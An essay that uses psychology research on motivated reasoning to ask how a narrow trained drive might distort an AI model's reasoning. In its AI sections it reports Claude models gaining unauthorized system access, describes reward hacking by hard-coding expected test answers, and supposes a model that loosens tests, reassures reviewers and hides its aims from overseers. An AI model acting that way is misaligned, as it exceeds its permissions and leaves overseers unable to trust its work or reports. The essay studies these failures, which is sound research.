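# Motivated Reasoning in People as a Model for How Narrow Drives Might Bend AI Reasoning

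## The question and the concepts it needs

Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by a wish for a particular conclusion. The wish affects what people recall, search for, doubt and accept, usually without any intent to deceive. Francis Bacon described the habit in 1620, and psychologists have argued over its causes for much of the past century. In August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the AI company Anthropic, named motivated reasoning as one of two faults in the behaviour of the company's Claude models, after some of them had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. If the term fits, decades of research on people might help to predict how such models go wrong. If it only seems to fit, that research could lead engineers to look for the wrong thing.

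### One more turn

A woman has a train at seven and means to be asleep by half past ten. At ten she is playing Civilization, a strategy game in which each turn leads straight into the next. She knows it is time to stop, but she tells herself that this turn is a bad place to stop and that half an hour less sleep is not so bad. *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes a similar evening and includes both excuses. The rest of this example extends it. At half past ten she remembers a morning last spring when she gave a good talk after five hours of sleep, but not the two mornings when she dozed through meetings. She has read that adults need seven to nine hours, but she reflects that this is an average and people vary. At eleven she works out that if she packs her bag now and skips breakfast, she can set the alarm twenty minutes later, and she is still playing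 at a quarter to twelve.

She never decided to miss her bedtime, and a sensible person might have had any one of those thoughts. Her reasoning looks motivated because the thoughts that came to her, whether she was remembering, arguing or finally planning her morning, all favoured another turn.

A slow clock would also have kept her up, but that would have been plain error. Plain error isn't biased in either direction (a fast clock would have sent her to bed early), and it ends as soon as somebody tells her the time. Her excuses are harder to get rid of, because when somebody answers one, she finds another.

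Lateness alone does not show which of these happened. Sleep researchers call the behaviour bedtime procrastination, which *Bedtime procrastination* (Kroese, De Ridder and colleagues, 2014) defines as failing to go to bed at the intended time when no outside circumstance prevents it. *Why we postpone sleep* (Suh, 2026) reports a study in which college students living on campus went to bed later than they had intended on 54% of nights. The most common reason they gave was losing track of time (32.6%), ahead of wanting some time for themselves (20%). Nauts and colleagues had already found both kinds of explanation when they interviewed 17 habitual procrastinators for *The Explanations People Give for Going to Bed Late* (2019). Someone who loses track of time does no reasoning about bedtime, so there is no reasoning for a wish to distort. Someone who stays up because she feels she has earned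 an hour may be reasoning soundly, or she may be using "I've earned it" as an excuse.

### Biased judgement, recruited planning and scheming

A wish can take over a person's abilities to different degrees. In the weaker form, it biases her judgement of evidence and rules as they come up. This is what happened for most of the woman's evening, as the question "should I stop now?" kept arising and she kept answering it badly.

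In the stronger form the wish recruits planning, which means that she plans flexibly, over many steps, to fulfil it. Resetting the alarm is a small example. For a larger one, suppose that from lunchtime she moved a morning meeting, cooked early, told her partner not to wait up and, when the partner proposed a film, found another evening for it. She takes all these steps only so that she can play, and when something gets in the way she finds a way round it. Someone with biased judgement reasons badly when an occasion arises, whereas someone whose planning the wish has recruited arranges the occasions. Evidence of biased judgement is therefore poor evidence of recruited planning, and plenty of people who cannot stop playing at ten spend none of the afternoon preparing to play.

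Scheming is different again, because it requires an overseer and knowledge of what one is hiding from them. Suppose a fourteen-year-old boy whose parents want him asleep by ten says good night, waits until their light goes out, and plays video games until one with the sound off. He knows what he wants and that his parents would forbid it, so he hides it now in order to have it later. The woman isn't hiding anything from anyone who could stop her, and the only person she might be fooling is herself.

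Writers on AI use "scheming" in roughly this sense, though their definitions differ. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines it as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from the intentions or interests of the people who build or deploy a system. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) splits that idea into separate claims: the system has such goals, it tends to pursue them of its own accord, it knows that they diverge from what people want, and it uses subterfuge for that reason. *SchemeArena* (2026) requires both a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power and deliberate hiding. However, its instructions for labelling transcripts count it as hiding when a system justifies its actions as benign or reasonable. The woman at her game does that too, and she is completely sincere. A labeller who has only a transcript could easily mistake motivated reasoning for scheming,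 so the definition has to specify that the hiding is done knowingly. Scheming is knowingly hiding one's aims from overseers in order to achieve them later.

### Terms from psychology

Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), which also proposed that people can believe what they like only to the extent that they can find seemingly reasonable grounds for it. A directional goal is the wish to reach a particular conclusion. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) gives the example of a coffee drinker who hears that a new study has found coffee to be unhealthy. Because the news threatens their enjoyment of coffee, the drinker has a reason to find fault with the study that is unrelated to its quality. An accuracy goal is the wish to reach whichever conclusion is correct, as when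 someone about to dive into a pool wants to know how deep it is.

Hutmacher and colleagues prefer to treat the two goals as separate, so one person can have both at once. The coffee drinker may badly want the truth about coffee and also badly want it to be good news. Motivated reasoning, in the usual narrow sense, occurs when the directional goal outweighs the accuracy goal. Other researchers put the goals at opposite ends of one scale, so that caring more about a particular answer means caring less about the right one. If the goals are separate, a sincere wish to be accurate doesn't guarantee unbiased reasoning.

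A convenient answer also doesn't prove that a wish produced it. In *Motivated Thinking*, Molden and Higgins recount how psychologists in the 1960s and 1970s came to explain many supposed cases of motivated reasoning as imperfect processing of information. For example, a student who expects to pass an exam but fails may blame bad luck simply because the failure was unexpected, not because their pride was hurt. Supporters of the two explanations argued for years before deciding that neither side could win, and later researchers turned to how motives and ordinary thinking interact.

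Rationalization is giving acceptable reasons for a choice or belief that other causes produced. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* gives the example of a man who has promised to pick up his partner at six but is deep in an interesting conversation then and stays for another couple of hours. Afterwards he works out why that was justified. The conversation kept him there and his reasons came later, whereas the woman's excuses came before each further turn and helped to cause it, although the two can look identical in writing.

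Goal shielding is the suppression of competing goals while a person pursues one of them, and it does not require the person to come up with reasons. *Managing conflicting goals through prioritization* describes it as one goal's activation inhibiting the "cognitive availability" of another. For example, a cook rushing to get six plates out does not think of the phone call he promised to make until the kitchen closes. *Internal security vs. external options* describes the process as largely automatic, and as stronger the more committed the person is. It is usually useful, because people would struggle to finish anything without it. In the woman's case, it would mean that for long stretches she made no excuses about the train because she was not thinking about it.

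### Language models and their training

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Its core is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that represents its strength. The weights come from training rather than from programmers setting them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that when the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance.

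Training happens in stages. During pretraining, the network processes an enormous amount of text and predicts each fragment of a word from the fragments before it. The right answer is always known, because it is whatever the writer wrote next. In learning to predict well, the network picks up grammar, facts and styles of argument.

Reinforcement learning comes later and gives the network much less information to learn from. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program. An automatic test, a person or another model scores the result, and the algorithm then changes the weights so that whatever preceded a high score becomes more likely to recur. If the model passed the tests by writing the expected answers into the code, without fixing the fault, it becomes more likely to do that again. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for earning a high score without doing the task.

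Reward hacking is one way a model could end up with a drive that nobody intended. "Drive" here means a lasting tendency to bring about some kind of outcome, whether or not it is felt, so the term covers both the woman's wish and a model's habit.

Many current models write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Models do not always include in it everything that affects what they do next, as Anthropic acknowledges in its account of how it investigates its own models. An agent is a language model that uses tools with little supervision. It writes a command, other software runs the command and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there, in some cases for more than a day.

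With a record of what an AI agent did, researchers can run an experiment that no psychologist can run on a person. In resampling, they restart the model from a chosen point in the record, often after editing what it sees, and check whether it acts differently. For the woman, this would mean going back to ten o'clock a hundred times, giving her a perfect stopping point on fifty of them, and counting how often she goes to bed. If she plays on just as often with the stopping point as without it, the awkward turn was not her reason for continuing.

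### The question about AI

Suppose a company has trained a model that is cooperative in nearly every respect, but flawed scoring has also given it one narrow drive to have its work marked as finished. The model can write software, weigh evidence, persuade readers and plan. Will it use these general abilities to serve that drive?

A narrow drive might bias only a model's judgement. The model would then take a failed test for a glitch in the test, and would read an ambiguous instruction in whatever way meant the job was already done. The drive might also shape the model's planning, in which case the model would work to raise its score directly, for example by loosening the tests before anyone runs them or writing notes to reassure a later reviewer. The model would be scheming only if it also knew that its overseers would object and hid its aim from them for that reason.

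Some AI safety researchers think this half-cooperative model is the likely one. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* contrasts it with a "classic schemer", an intelligent adversary whose unified motives require control of the whole world's resources. It attributes much of the risk to models that are only partly driven to score well and are otherwise benign. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* focuses on an AI that largely wants to help but does sloppy safety work because of its drive to score well. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes the overselling and cheating of current models to motivated reasoning and "subconscious" drives and heuristics, and expresses doubt that they are intentional sabotage. That diagnosis rests mostly on one researcher's work with two Claude models, and the researcher calls it speculative.

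People are the obvious place to look for an answer because they are the only general reasoners whose desires anyone has studied at length. A person has many partial desires, such as those for sleep, sugar and praise, which all draw on the same memory, command of language and ability to plan. A stray drive in a model would similarly draw on the model's general abilities.

People and AI systems may also learn in similar ways. Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* describes the brain as doing reinforcement learning. If a trip to see lions ends in a mauling, the brain becomes less likely to make such plans, and if the trip goes better than expected, it becomes more likely to. A commenter on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* suggests that motivated reasoning "sort of rhymes with reward hacking", since both might arise wherever one part of a system produces proposals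 and learns to exploit the part that evaluates them. If so, the woman's excuses exploit her better judgement in the way the planted answers exploit the test. The commenter offers the comparison with reward hacking as an analogy, without experimental evidence.

The comparison can also mislead, partly because brains and networks differ and partly because faults that tend to go together in people need not go together in AIs. Redwood Research warns of the second problem after remarking that a human colleague who oversold work, played down problems and cheated as these models do would seem pathologically dishonest. An employer who caught someone making up excuses to stop early might reasonably wonder about other faults, but a model may make the same excuses without having them.

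A model's excuse may not even have a drive behind it. Models are pretrained on many passages in which people explain away what they have done, and a model could produce a fluent excuse because such passages usually continue that way. The woman's excuses are informative because she plainly wants to play, but it is unclear whether a model has any such wish.

Psychologists also disagree about which wishes can bend reasoning. Kunda counted any preference about the outcome, including the wish to save effort or to continue something enjoyable. On a rival view, which Hutmacher and colleagues find persuasive but regard as unsettled, such wishes matter only to the extent that they affect a person's idea of who she is, so the coffee drinker is defending being a coffee drinker more than the next cup. A drive to have tasks marked as finished looks much more like a wish to save effort than a wish to defend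 an identity. The human evidence therefore applies to it fairly directly if Kunda's view is right, but if the rival view is right, much of that evidence concerns a sense of identity that a model may not have.

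## Theories of how a desire shapes reasoning

In *The case for motivated reasoning*, Kunda argued that a wish changes beliefs indirectly, by affecting which memories come to mind, which rules of inference people apply and which new beliefs they build. Why people have this bias is a separate question, and psychologists, economists and AI researchers have given very different answers.

### Building a case for a welcome conclusion

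Suppose, as in a similar example from Kunda, that a new student wants to believe she will do well at university. When she searches her memory, she recalls her successes at school more readily than her failures. She combines these memories with what she knows about the world to form new beliefs, such as a theory that stubborn people like her do well on long courses. If all this makes a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, she concludes that she will succeed; otherwise, she has to accept the unwelcome answer.

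She feels objective throughout, because her memories are real and each step of her reasoning is sensible. She doesn't notice that she has consulted only part of what she knows. If she had wished for the opposite, she would have remembered other things and might have made an equally good case for the opposite conclusion.

The woman who stayed up playing Civilization shows the choice of rules more clearly. She trusted her memory of one good talk after a short night, but dismissed the recommended hours of sleep as only an average. Either rule can be reasonable, since personal experience is some evidence and averages hide variation, but together they let her generalize from a single morning and ignore a large body of research. People ordinarily use different statistical rules on different occasions, depending on what the situation brings to mind. Kunda proposes that a wish can also bring a rule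 to mind.

The need for a justification keeps people from believing whatever they like. Kunda's evidence comes largely from experiments in which people moved towards a convenient belief but stopped well short of it. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith induced people to describe a boring task as very enjoyable and exciting. Those people later rated the task at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with the usual rating of about −0.45. In a later experiment by Kunda and two colleagues, both extraverts and introverts rated themselves as more extraverted when led to believe that extraversion was beneficial than when led to believe that introversion was. The extraverts still rated themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts did. Kunda infers that people's existing beliefs hold them back, but that people consult a favourable selection of those beliefs.

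That inference is indirect, because a rating shows someone's conclusion but not what they searched through to reach it. Recall speed gives more direct support. People who had come to see introversion as desirable were faster to recall their own introverted behaviour and slower to recall their extraverted behaviour.

The constraint is looser when the question is vague. David Dunning and colleagues found that people are more likely to rate themselves above average on traits with many possible meanings than on traits with one clear meaning. Asking them to use a specific definition reduced the effect. Someone who wants to think of himself as sensitive can define sensitivity as the kind he has. Presumably, someone who wants to believe he obeyed a vague rule can likewise choose an interpretation that fits what he did.

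An accuracy goal makes people think longer and use the methods they consider best, but this improves their reasoning only if those methods are good. In one experiment that Kunda describes, people who expected to justify their predictions gave irrelevant details more weight than other people did, apparently because they had thought about the details more. People can also think carefully and still be biased. People who expected to date one of three strangers gave that person more attention, remembered more about them and liked them better. Kunda attributes the closer attention to wanting to know what their date was like, and the greater liking to wanting the date to be nice.

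Kunda's theory concerns biased judgement. She excluded studies in which a motive governs what people do or what information they seek, unless their behaviour was a sign of biased reasoning. So the theory doesn't explain how a desire could lead someone to plan ways of satisfying it, and evidence for the theory doesn't show that a desire can direct someone's actions for hours.

### Honest checks and a convenient stopping point

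Kunda's theory resembles the work of psychologist Arie Kruglanski and colleagues, who put more weight on when people stop thinking. In their model, a person considers much the same things in the same order whatever they want, but the wish affects when the process "freezes" into a conclusion. Kunda thought that a wish could also change what the person considers. Simple arithmetic shows, though, that affecting when a person stops is enough to produce a very large bias.

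Suppose a shopkeeper hopes that a new window display has raised sales, but it has made no difference. He can compare this week with last week, or this month with the same month last year, or look only at weekdays, or only at the goods in the window. Suppose also that he makes each check honestly, that the checks are independent, and that each has a 20% chance of supporting a false claim. If he makes one check and accepts the result, he has a 20% chance of being misled.

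Now suppose that he keeps checking until something supports the claim. He avoids error only if every check comes out against the claim, and the chance of that is 0.8 for one check, 0.64 for two, and 0.8ⁿ for *n*. His chance of being misled is therefore 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 48.8% within three checks and 89.3% within ten. The table compares this with making every check and going with the majority.

| Number of checks | Misled if he stops at the first support | Misled if he makes them all and goes with the majority |
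|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 86.6% | 2.0% |

He hasn't faked anything, and anyone who repeated his last calculation would get the same answer. His mistake is to treat the earlier checks as failed attempts and the last one as the measurement. If he considered all nine results, stopping early would do much less harm, because one favourable result after eight unfavourable ones is obviously poor evidence.

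Other people also learn less from his success in finding support when he allows himself more tries. Suppose a check supports a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. A single favourable check is then four times as likely if the display worked as if it didn't. With three tries, he finds support for a true claim 99.2% of the time and for a false one 48.8% of the time, so the ratio falls to about two. With ten tries it is about 1.1, so the fact that he found support is almost no evidence that the display worked.

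A person can stop checking a welcome claim early and keep checking an unwelcome one until a check fails. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called these habits motivated stopping and motivated continuation in a 2007 essay.

Greater reasoning power can make this worse. A quick and inventive shopkeeper thinks of more comparisons in an evening than a slow one does, which makes him more reliable in the right-hand column of the table but less reliable in the middle column. His checks may also be better, but that may not make up for the larger number of them. If he halves the error rate of each check to 10% and makes up to seven checks, he will be misled 52.2% of the time, which is more often than with three of the cruder checks. With up to twelve, the figure is 71.8%. Ability protects such a reasoner only if the lower error rate outweighs the effect of the added checks. Ability also loosens Kunda's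 constraint, because someone who is good at arguments can construct a respectable case where someone less skilled would have to give up.

The arithmetic overstates how often extra checks mislead him, because real checks are rarely independent. If all ten comparisons rely on the same faulty till, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and if they always do, ten checks mislead him no more often than one. Experiments are needed to show whether more capable people really are more biased.

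### Persuading other people

False beliefs about sales or sleep ought to leave people worse off, so anyone explaining the bias has to find a compensating benefit or argue that there isn't one.

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1976 that self-deception helps animals deceive others. Deception among animals will lead natural selection to favour those that spot it, and this will in turn favour deceivers who are unaware of their own motives and so give no sign of them. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) developed the idea for people in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*. They argued that people who believe their own story show none of the cues of conscious lying, avoid the mental effort of lying, and may face milder retribution if others find them out. Their account also covers people who merely think too well of themselves, because unwarranted confidence can impress others. According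 to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, the psychologist Cameron Anderson showed in 2012 that others see overconfident people as more competent, and that such people have higher status.

To explain how one person could be both the liar and the dupe, Von Hippel and Trivers propose that mental processes can be cut off from one another, so that someone might hold an unconscious memory that contradicts a conscious one. Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, finds this convincing but thinks psychologists apply it too freely. For Pinker, self-deception requires two representations of the same fact, one accurate and one false, and the part of the mind with the accurate one must control what the other part learns. A thermostat that reads two degrees high isn't deceiving itself, and neither is a man who overrates his looks, unless his mind also holds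 an accurate estimate.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to argue with one another. A speaker trying to convince someone, even honestly, has little use for arguments against his own side, so he mostly comes up with arguments for it and can leave the criticism to his listeners. Their theory predicts that people will judge their own arguments more leniently than other people's, and that a group whose members disagree will reason better than any of them would alone.

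Both versions explain why people would hold their private beliefs to the standard of Kunda's dispassionate observer, even though no such observer is present. If people will later have to defend their beliefs aloud, it makes sense to adopt only those they could defend.

The best objection is that much motivated reasoning has no audience. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth makes this case in *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, the essay with the example of playing Civilization in the evening. Nobody else cares whether the player goes to bed, so there is nobody to persuade. Wentworth's other example involves other people, but the bias hurts the person who has it. People who are plainly at fault instinctively explain why they did nothing wrong, though an apology would often serve them best.

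A defender of the social explanation could reply that people carry a habit into settings where it is useless, and that the player is arguing with an imaginary audience. Wentworth grants that one can tell such a story, but objects that nobody who started from the social explanation would have predicted the Civilization case. That seems fair, although it counts more against persuasion as the whole explanation than as part of it. Wentworth himself accepts that the man who kept his partner waiting might win the argument more easily if he believed his own excuse.

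### Beliefs that comfort or motivate

Economists have suggested that people benefit from false beliefs directly, with no audience involved. Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, start from the observation that people enjoy looking forward to good things. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, start from the observation that confident people try harder. Both pairs treat a belief as something with benefits and costs, which in rough form are:

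*value of a belief = comfort + motivation − harm from worse decisions − effort of keeping contrary evidence out of mind*

To compare the comfort of optimism with its harm, suppose that a job applicant overrates her chances by *d* percentage points. Each point gives her 2 units of pleasant anticipation. The total harm is 0.1 × *d*² units, which starts small because a slight error hardly changes what she does. She might apply for one fewer of the other jobs, for example. With one point of optimism she gains 2 units and loses 0.1. With ten points she gains 20 and loses 10, which is her largest net gain. At twenty points she gains and loses 40, and beyond that she would be better off with an accurate estimate.

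A little optimism does almost no harm, so Brunnermeier and Parker conclude that some is generally worth having. The calculation also shows why people should be more realistic when more is at stake. If the harm doubles to 0.2 × *d*², the best amount of optimism falls from ten points to five.

Bénabou and Tirole's argument depends on people's tendency to give too little weight to the future. Suppose a project takes a man 30 units of effort today and has a 40% chance of paying 100 later. It is worth 40 on average, so he ought to do it. But if he gives later rewards only 60% of their proper weight, the project feels worth only 24, and he doesn't start. If he believed his chance was 55%, it would feel worth 33, and the false belief would offset his impatience. But if his real chance were 20%, the same belief would lead him to spend 30 units of effort on something worth 20.

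Pinker has a strong objection to explanations of this kind. If someone acts too timidly on accurate information, the natural remedy is to change the rule for acting, because falsifying the information would spoil other decisions that depend on it. Pinker imagines a man who keeps dressing too warmly for the weather. If he resets his thermometer to read 70° when it is 65°, he will dress more lightly. But he also uses the thermometer to decide when to bring in his potted plants, and one night it will read 35° when it is 30° and the plants will die. He would do better to change his rule about when to wear a sweater.

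Pinker applies this to a person who has a 35% chance of success in a venture that is worth the risk. Evolution could have produced a mind that acts only when it believes the odds are above 50% and deludes itself into believing they are 70%, or one that acts whenever the odds are above 30% and knows they are 35%. Both take the risk, but the first has a false belief that can cause trouble elsewhere. Scientific American argues more briefly that if motivation were the goal, people would simply have evolved to be more motivated. It adds that feeling good does not by itself affect survival.

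This objection weakens the claim that evolution favoured comforting beliefs more than the claim that people have uses for them. The impatient man in the example cannot adjust how much he cares about the future, so a false belief may be his only way to compensate. Pinker anticipates the reply that human minds are badly designed, and warns that it can excuse any theory. Bénabou and Tirole at least name the defect and say which false belief would compensate for it, so their version is harder to dismiss than a general appeal to the benefits of optimism.

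### Learning from one's own actions

Fiery Cushman defends rationalization in *Rationalization is rational* (2020). Cushman argues that people do many things out of habit, instinct or respect for custom, without working out the consequences. These influences often contain useful information that people have never put into words. A person can make this information available to deliberate reasoning by asking "what would I have had to believe and want for that to be a sensible thing to do?" and adopting the answer.

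Cushman calls rationalization a useful fiction because people did not act on the reasons they invent, but can reason better with them afterwards. Suppose a hiker crosses a slope by a roundabout path without thinking about it and, when asked why, says that the direct path looked loose. She may only have been following a habit she picked up from years of walking with her father. But if the habit exists because direct paths on such slopes tend to be loose, her invented reason is true, and she can use it to plan tomorrow's route.

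The weakness of Cushman's explanation is that people can extract from a habit or craving only the information it contains. A habit tested by experience may well contain some truth about slopes, but a craving mostly indicates that something is pleasant. The woman playing Civilization could reasonably learn from her behaviour that she likes the game more than she had supposed. Instead she concludes that a short night will do her no harm, and her craving contains no information about that. The explanation also fits her less well than the man who stayed to talk, because her excuses came before she acted.

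### Thoughts that feel rewarding

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks motivated reasoning can be explained without assuming it has a benefit, because it follows from how brains choose what to think. *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* describes the human brain as having a model of the world, which it corrects whenever a prediction fails. A child who sees a ball land without bouncing stops expecting that ball to bounce. The brain also does reinforcement learning, which makes plans that turned out badly less attractive.

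Byrnes uses "valence" to mean a brain signal that determines whether the current thought continues. A thought with positive valence stays active and may lead to action, but if the valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and finds another, partly at random. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that swims straight while things are going well and otherwise tumbles into a new direction. Because valence attaches to thoughts rather than activities, someone can have mixed feelings about going to the gym. The thought "I will keep my New Year's resolution" can have positive valence even if "I will go to the loud, cold, smelly gym" has negative valence and describes the same trip.

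Valence is also different from pleasure. Walking upstairs to fetch a sweater isn't enjoyable, but the thought of it appeals to someone who is cold, because the thought includes the sweater.

A brain like this has some protection against wishful thinking, because failed predictions correct its model even when the correction is unwelcome. In *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs* (2023), Byrnes points out that people don't spend all day opening their wallets in the hope of finding them full of cash. But people choose what to look at and think about, and reward influences those choices, so a desire can still bias the evidence they learn from. Byrnes imagines wanting to believe that socialists are violent. He couldn't just decide to believe it, but he could search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top fifty and avoid thinking about what he was doing. His brain would then learn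 from this biased sample in the usual way and come to hold the belief sincerely, which is the shopkeeper's error on a larger scale.

The bias can begin well before a person sees any evidence. People know from experience that engaging seriously with a good argument against something they believe may make them doubt it. If that doubt would be unpleasant, the idea of reading the argument is unpleasant too, so they tend not to read it.

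Byrnes gives a more detailed account of how people search for ideas. A man who wants to open a coconut holds the ending in mind ("and then the coconut is open") and looks for steps that would lead to it. Because he likes the ending, each thought along the way feels attractive too, so he keeps going. If he tries to work out how his own design for a gadget might fail, the ending he holds in mind is embarrassing and means more work. Every thought along the way is then slightly unpleasant, and he is inclined to give up easily. He therefore searches longer for steps toward an ending he likes than toward one he dislikes, even if he has not decided that the design is good.

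Valence can also affect how people categorize things. Byrnes describes a person who likes religion, dislikes Scientology and therefore feels that Scientology isn't really a religion. The brain groups things by how they feel as well as by how they look, so a disliked example seems not to belong in a category the person likes. Wishes could similarly affect how people interpret rules. A person who has cut a corner may sincerely feel that "cheating" is the wrong word for it, because cheating is bad and what they did doesn't feel bad.

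An obvious difficulty is that people dwell on things they hate to think about. Byrnes gives the example of a parent whose child has missed curfew and who imagines an injury, then an arrest, then a murder. He concedes that these thoughts are a counterexample, since they are not at all rewarding. He argues that anxiety holds attention in place by a separate, involuntary route, as a bad itch does. The parent rejects each thought, but the brain keeps producing another on the same subject.

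Astral Codex Ten raised a similar puzzle about vision with its example of the lions. Recognizing a lion is very unpleasant, so if the parts of the brain that handle vision learned from reward in the ordinary way, they would learn not to recognize lions, and the person would soon be killed. In a reply in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Byrnes suggests that one region involved in visual attention is rewarded differently. It gets a burst of dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, when something scary or exciting is happening, so noticing the lion is rewarded. If Byrnes is right, brains avoid wishful seeing partly because some of their parts learn from a separate reward, and reasoning about sleep or politics may have no equivalent protection.

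People can also learn to reason well where mistakes hurt them. Byrnes notes that hardly anyone fools themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. A false belief about politics rarely harms the believer directly. Brunnermeier and Parker would predict the same pattern, because a comforting belief about politics does the believer less harm than one about rain. The pattern therefore doesn't help to choose between the two explanations.

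The main worry about Byrnes's account is that it may be too flexible. Byrnes says it should feel "almost tautological" that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence, and that any apparent exception must have had some motive behind it. He also allows that people sometimes want to fail, like a small child who makes a show of being unable to pick up a bowl. If one can always appeal to a hidden wish, almost any conclusion can count as wishful. His claim about where bias enters is easier to test. If he is right, a wish should mainly affect what people attend to and how long they search, and have much less effect on what they learn from evidence they cannot avoid.

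### A short-sighted planner and a far-sighted one

Wentworth's own explanation in *Why Motivated Reasoning?* also treats the bias as a defect. In Wentworth's model, the brain has two processes for evaluating plans. The older one is emotional and short-sighted, and looks for whatever will feel good soon. The newer one considers the long term, including reputation and what other people have said is right or wrong. The older process still tries outputs until something pleasant results, but some of those outputs now go to the newer process. At ten o'clock, the newer process favours going to bed, so the older one tries out thoughts until "this turn isn't a natural stopping point" gets the player another ten minutes of the game. The newer process, which is part of the player's own mind, fills the role of Kunda's dispassionate observer.

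If the defect is harmful, we might expect evolution to have removed it. Wentworth replies that human intelligence is recent and still changing quickly, and that people's mental ability varies widely, which suggests that evolution is still shaping it. In a comment on the essay, Byrnes thinks this concedes too much. He notes that nobody asks why evolution didn't give humans the ability to fly. He argues that any brain that searches for thoughts that seem good will learn to avoid thinking about unpleasant possibilities, and he doubts that evolution had a better method of thinking available.

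Another commenter raises what is probably the best objection to Wentworth's model. If the short-sighted planner causes motivated reasoning, people should engage in it only when they have something to gain in the short term. But gamblers overrate their next lottery ticket and competitors overrate their chances of winning, and neither seems to get an immediate reward unless the belief itself is rewarding. If it is, the model begins to resemble Brunnermeier and Parker's.

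A third commenter offers an explanation, which they call "kinda vibesy", that would cover the gamblers. A planner can imagine many possible sequences of actions and outcomes, give extra weight to those that end well, and see which actions they contain. It must revise only its own choices, not the facts about what follows from them. Suppose that the woman has an 80% chance of being tired tomorrow if she plays until midnight. If she gives four times the weight to the mornings on which she is fresh, because she wants to be fresh, the two possibilities come out equal (0.8 × 1 against 0.2 × 4). The extra weight is harmless if she uses it only to choose what to do. But if it affects her beliefs, she now thinks that her chance of being tired is only 50%. A gambler who made the same mistake would overrate his ticket even without a short-term reward.

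### Minds with no social ancestry

These explanations make different predictions about a mind whose ancestors never had to get along with anyone. If the bias exists to help persuade others, a solitary animal shouldn't have it, and neither should a machine that was never rewarded for being convincing. But any long process that rewards a mind for winning over an audience could have a similar effect to evolution, so it matters whether a machine's training included such an audience.

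The economists' explanations can apply to a mind that does not live among others. Comforting beliefs require a mind that enjoys looking forward to things, which rules out many possible minds. Motivating beliefs require only a mind that acts badly on accurate information and cannot change the rule by which it acts. An engineer who could change the rule would gain nothing by installing a false belief, for the reasons Pinker gives. A learning process cannot plan ahead, though, and might produce whichever change came first. Cushman's explanation applies to any mind whose habits contain information that its deliberate reasoning lacks, but a mind that made all its decisions in one way would not benefit from rationalizing.

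Wentworth and Byrnes disagree about motivated reasoning in other animals. Wentworth thinks general long-range planning is more or less unique to humans, so other mammals should rarely show this bias. If it were widespread among them, that would suggest it is useful after all. Byrnes sees no evidence either way and asks how anyone could tell whether a dog or a mouse does it. Wentworth's model implies that the bias should appear wherever a short-sighted process learns what a more careful one will let through. Byrnes's model implies it should appear in any mind that keeps or drops thoughts according to how rewarding they seem, and he expects future AI to have it.

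The two models also differ on whether a wish can make someone plan ahead. Wentworth's short-sighted process might produce excuses all evening, but it wouldn't lead someone at lunchtime to move the next day's meeting so they could play a game at ten that night. In Byrnes's account, the signal that makes an excuse attractive also makes plans attractive, and it can respond to rewards that come later. For example, a dull walk can appeal to a hungry person because there is candy at the end. A strong enough wish could therefore bias someone's judgement at ten and also lead them to rearrange their afternoon beforehand.

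## Experiments on whether wanting a conclusion changes judgement

On Byrnes's account, a wish should mainly affect what people attend to and how long they search. To test this, an experimenter can give everyone the same evidence and vary only what they hope it will show. Psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez did this with strips of ordinary paper in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). They told students that a strip dipped in saliva would show whether they lacked an enzyme, and that people without it were prone to illness later in life. They told some students that the strip would turn green if they had the enzyme, and others that it would turn green if they lacked it. The strip never changed colour, so the first group got bad news and the second got good news.

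The students with bad news waited longer before accepting that the test was over, and more of them repeated it. They also thought of more reasons why the result might be wrong, such as unusual meals or poor sleep in the days before. In another experiment by Ditto and Lopez, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards that held mostly unflattering information. According to an account on Decision Science News, those who liked the student kept looking for something nice to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few cards.

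This is the shopkeeper's selective stopping in real people. But people could also have reasons other than a wish for good news to dip a second strip. Most students have good reason to think they are healthy, so a bad result is surprising as well as unwelcome, and it is sensible to double-check a surprising result. A bad result also calls for action, such as a visit to the doctor, and it makes sense to repeat a free test first.

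### Better logic from an unwelcome rule

A wish can also improve someone's reasoning. *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) showed this with a well-known puzzle. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides read E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose which cards must be turned over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people overlook the 7 and choose the 4, which cannot break the rule whatever is on its back. Only about a fifth of people usually solve the puzzle, and offering money helps little.

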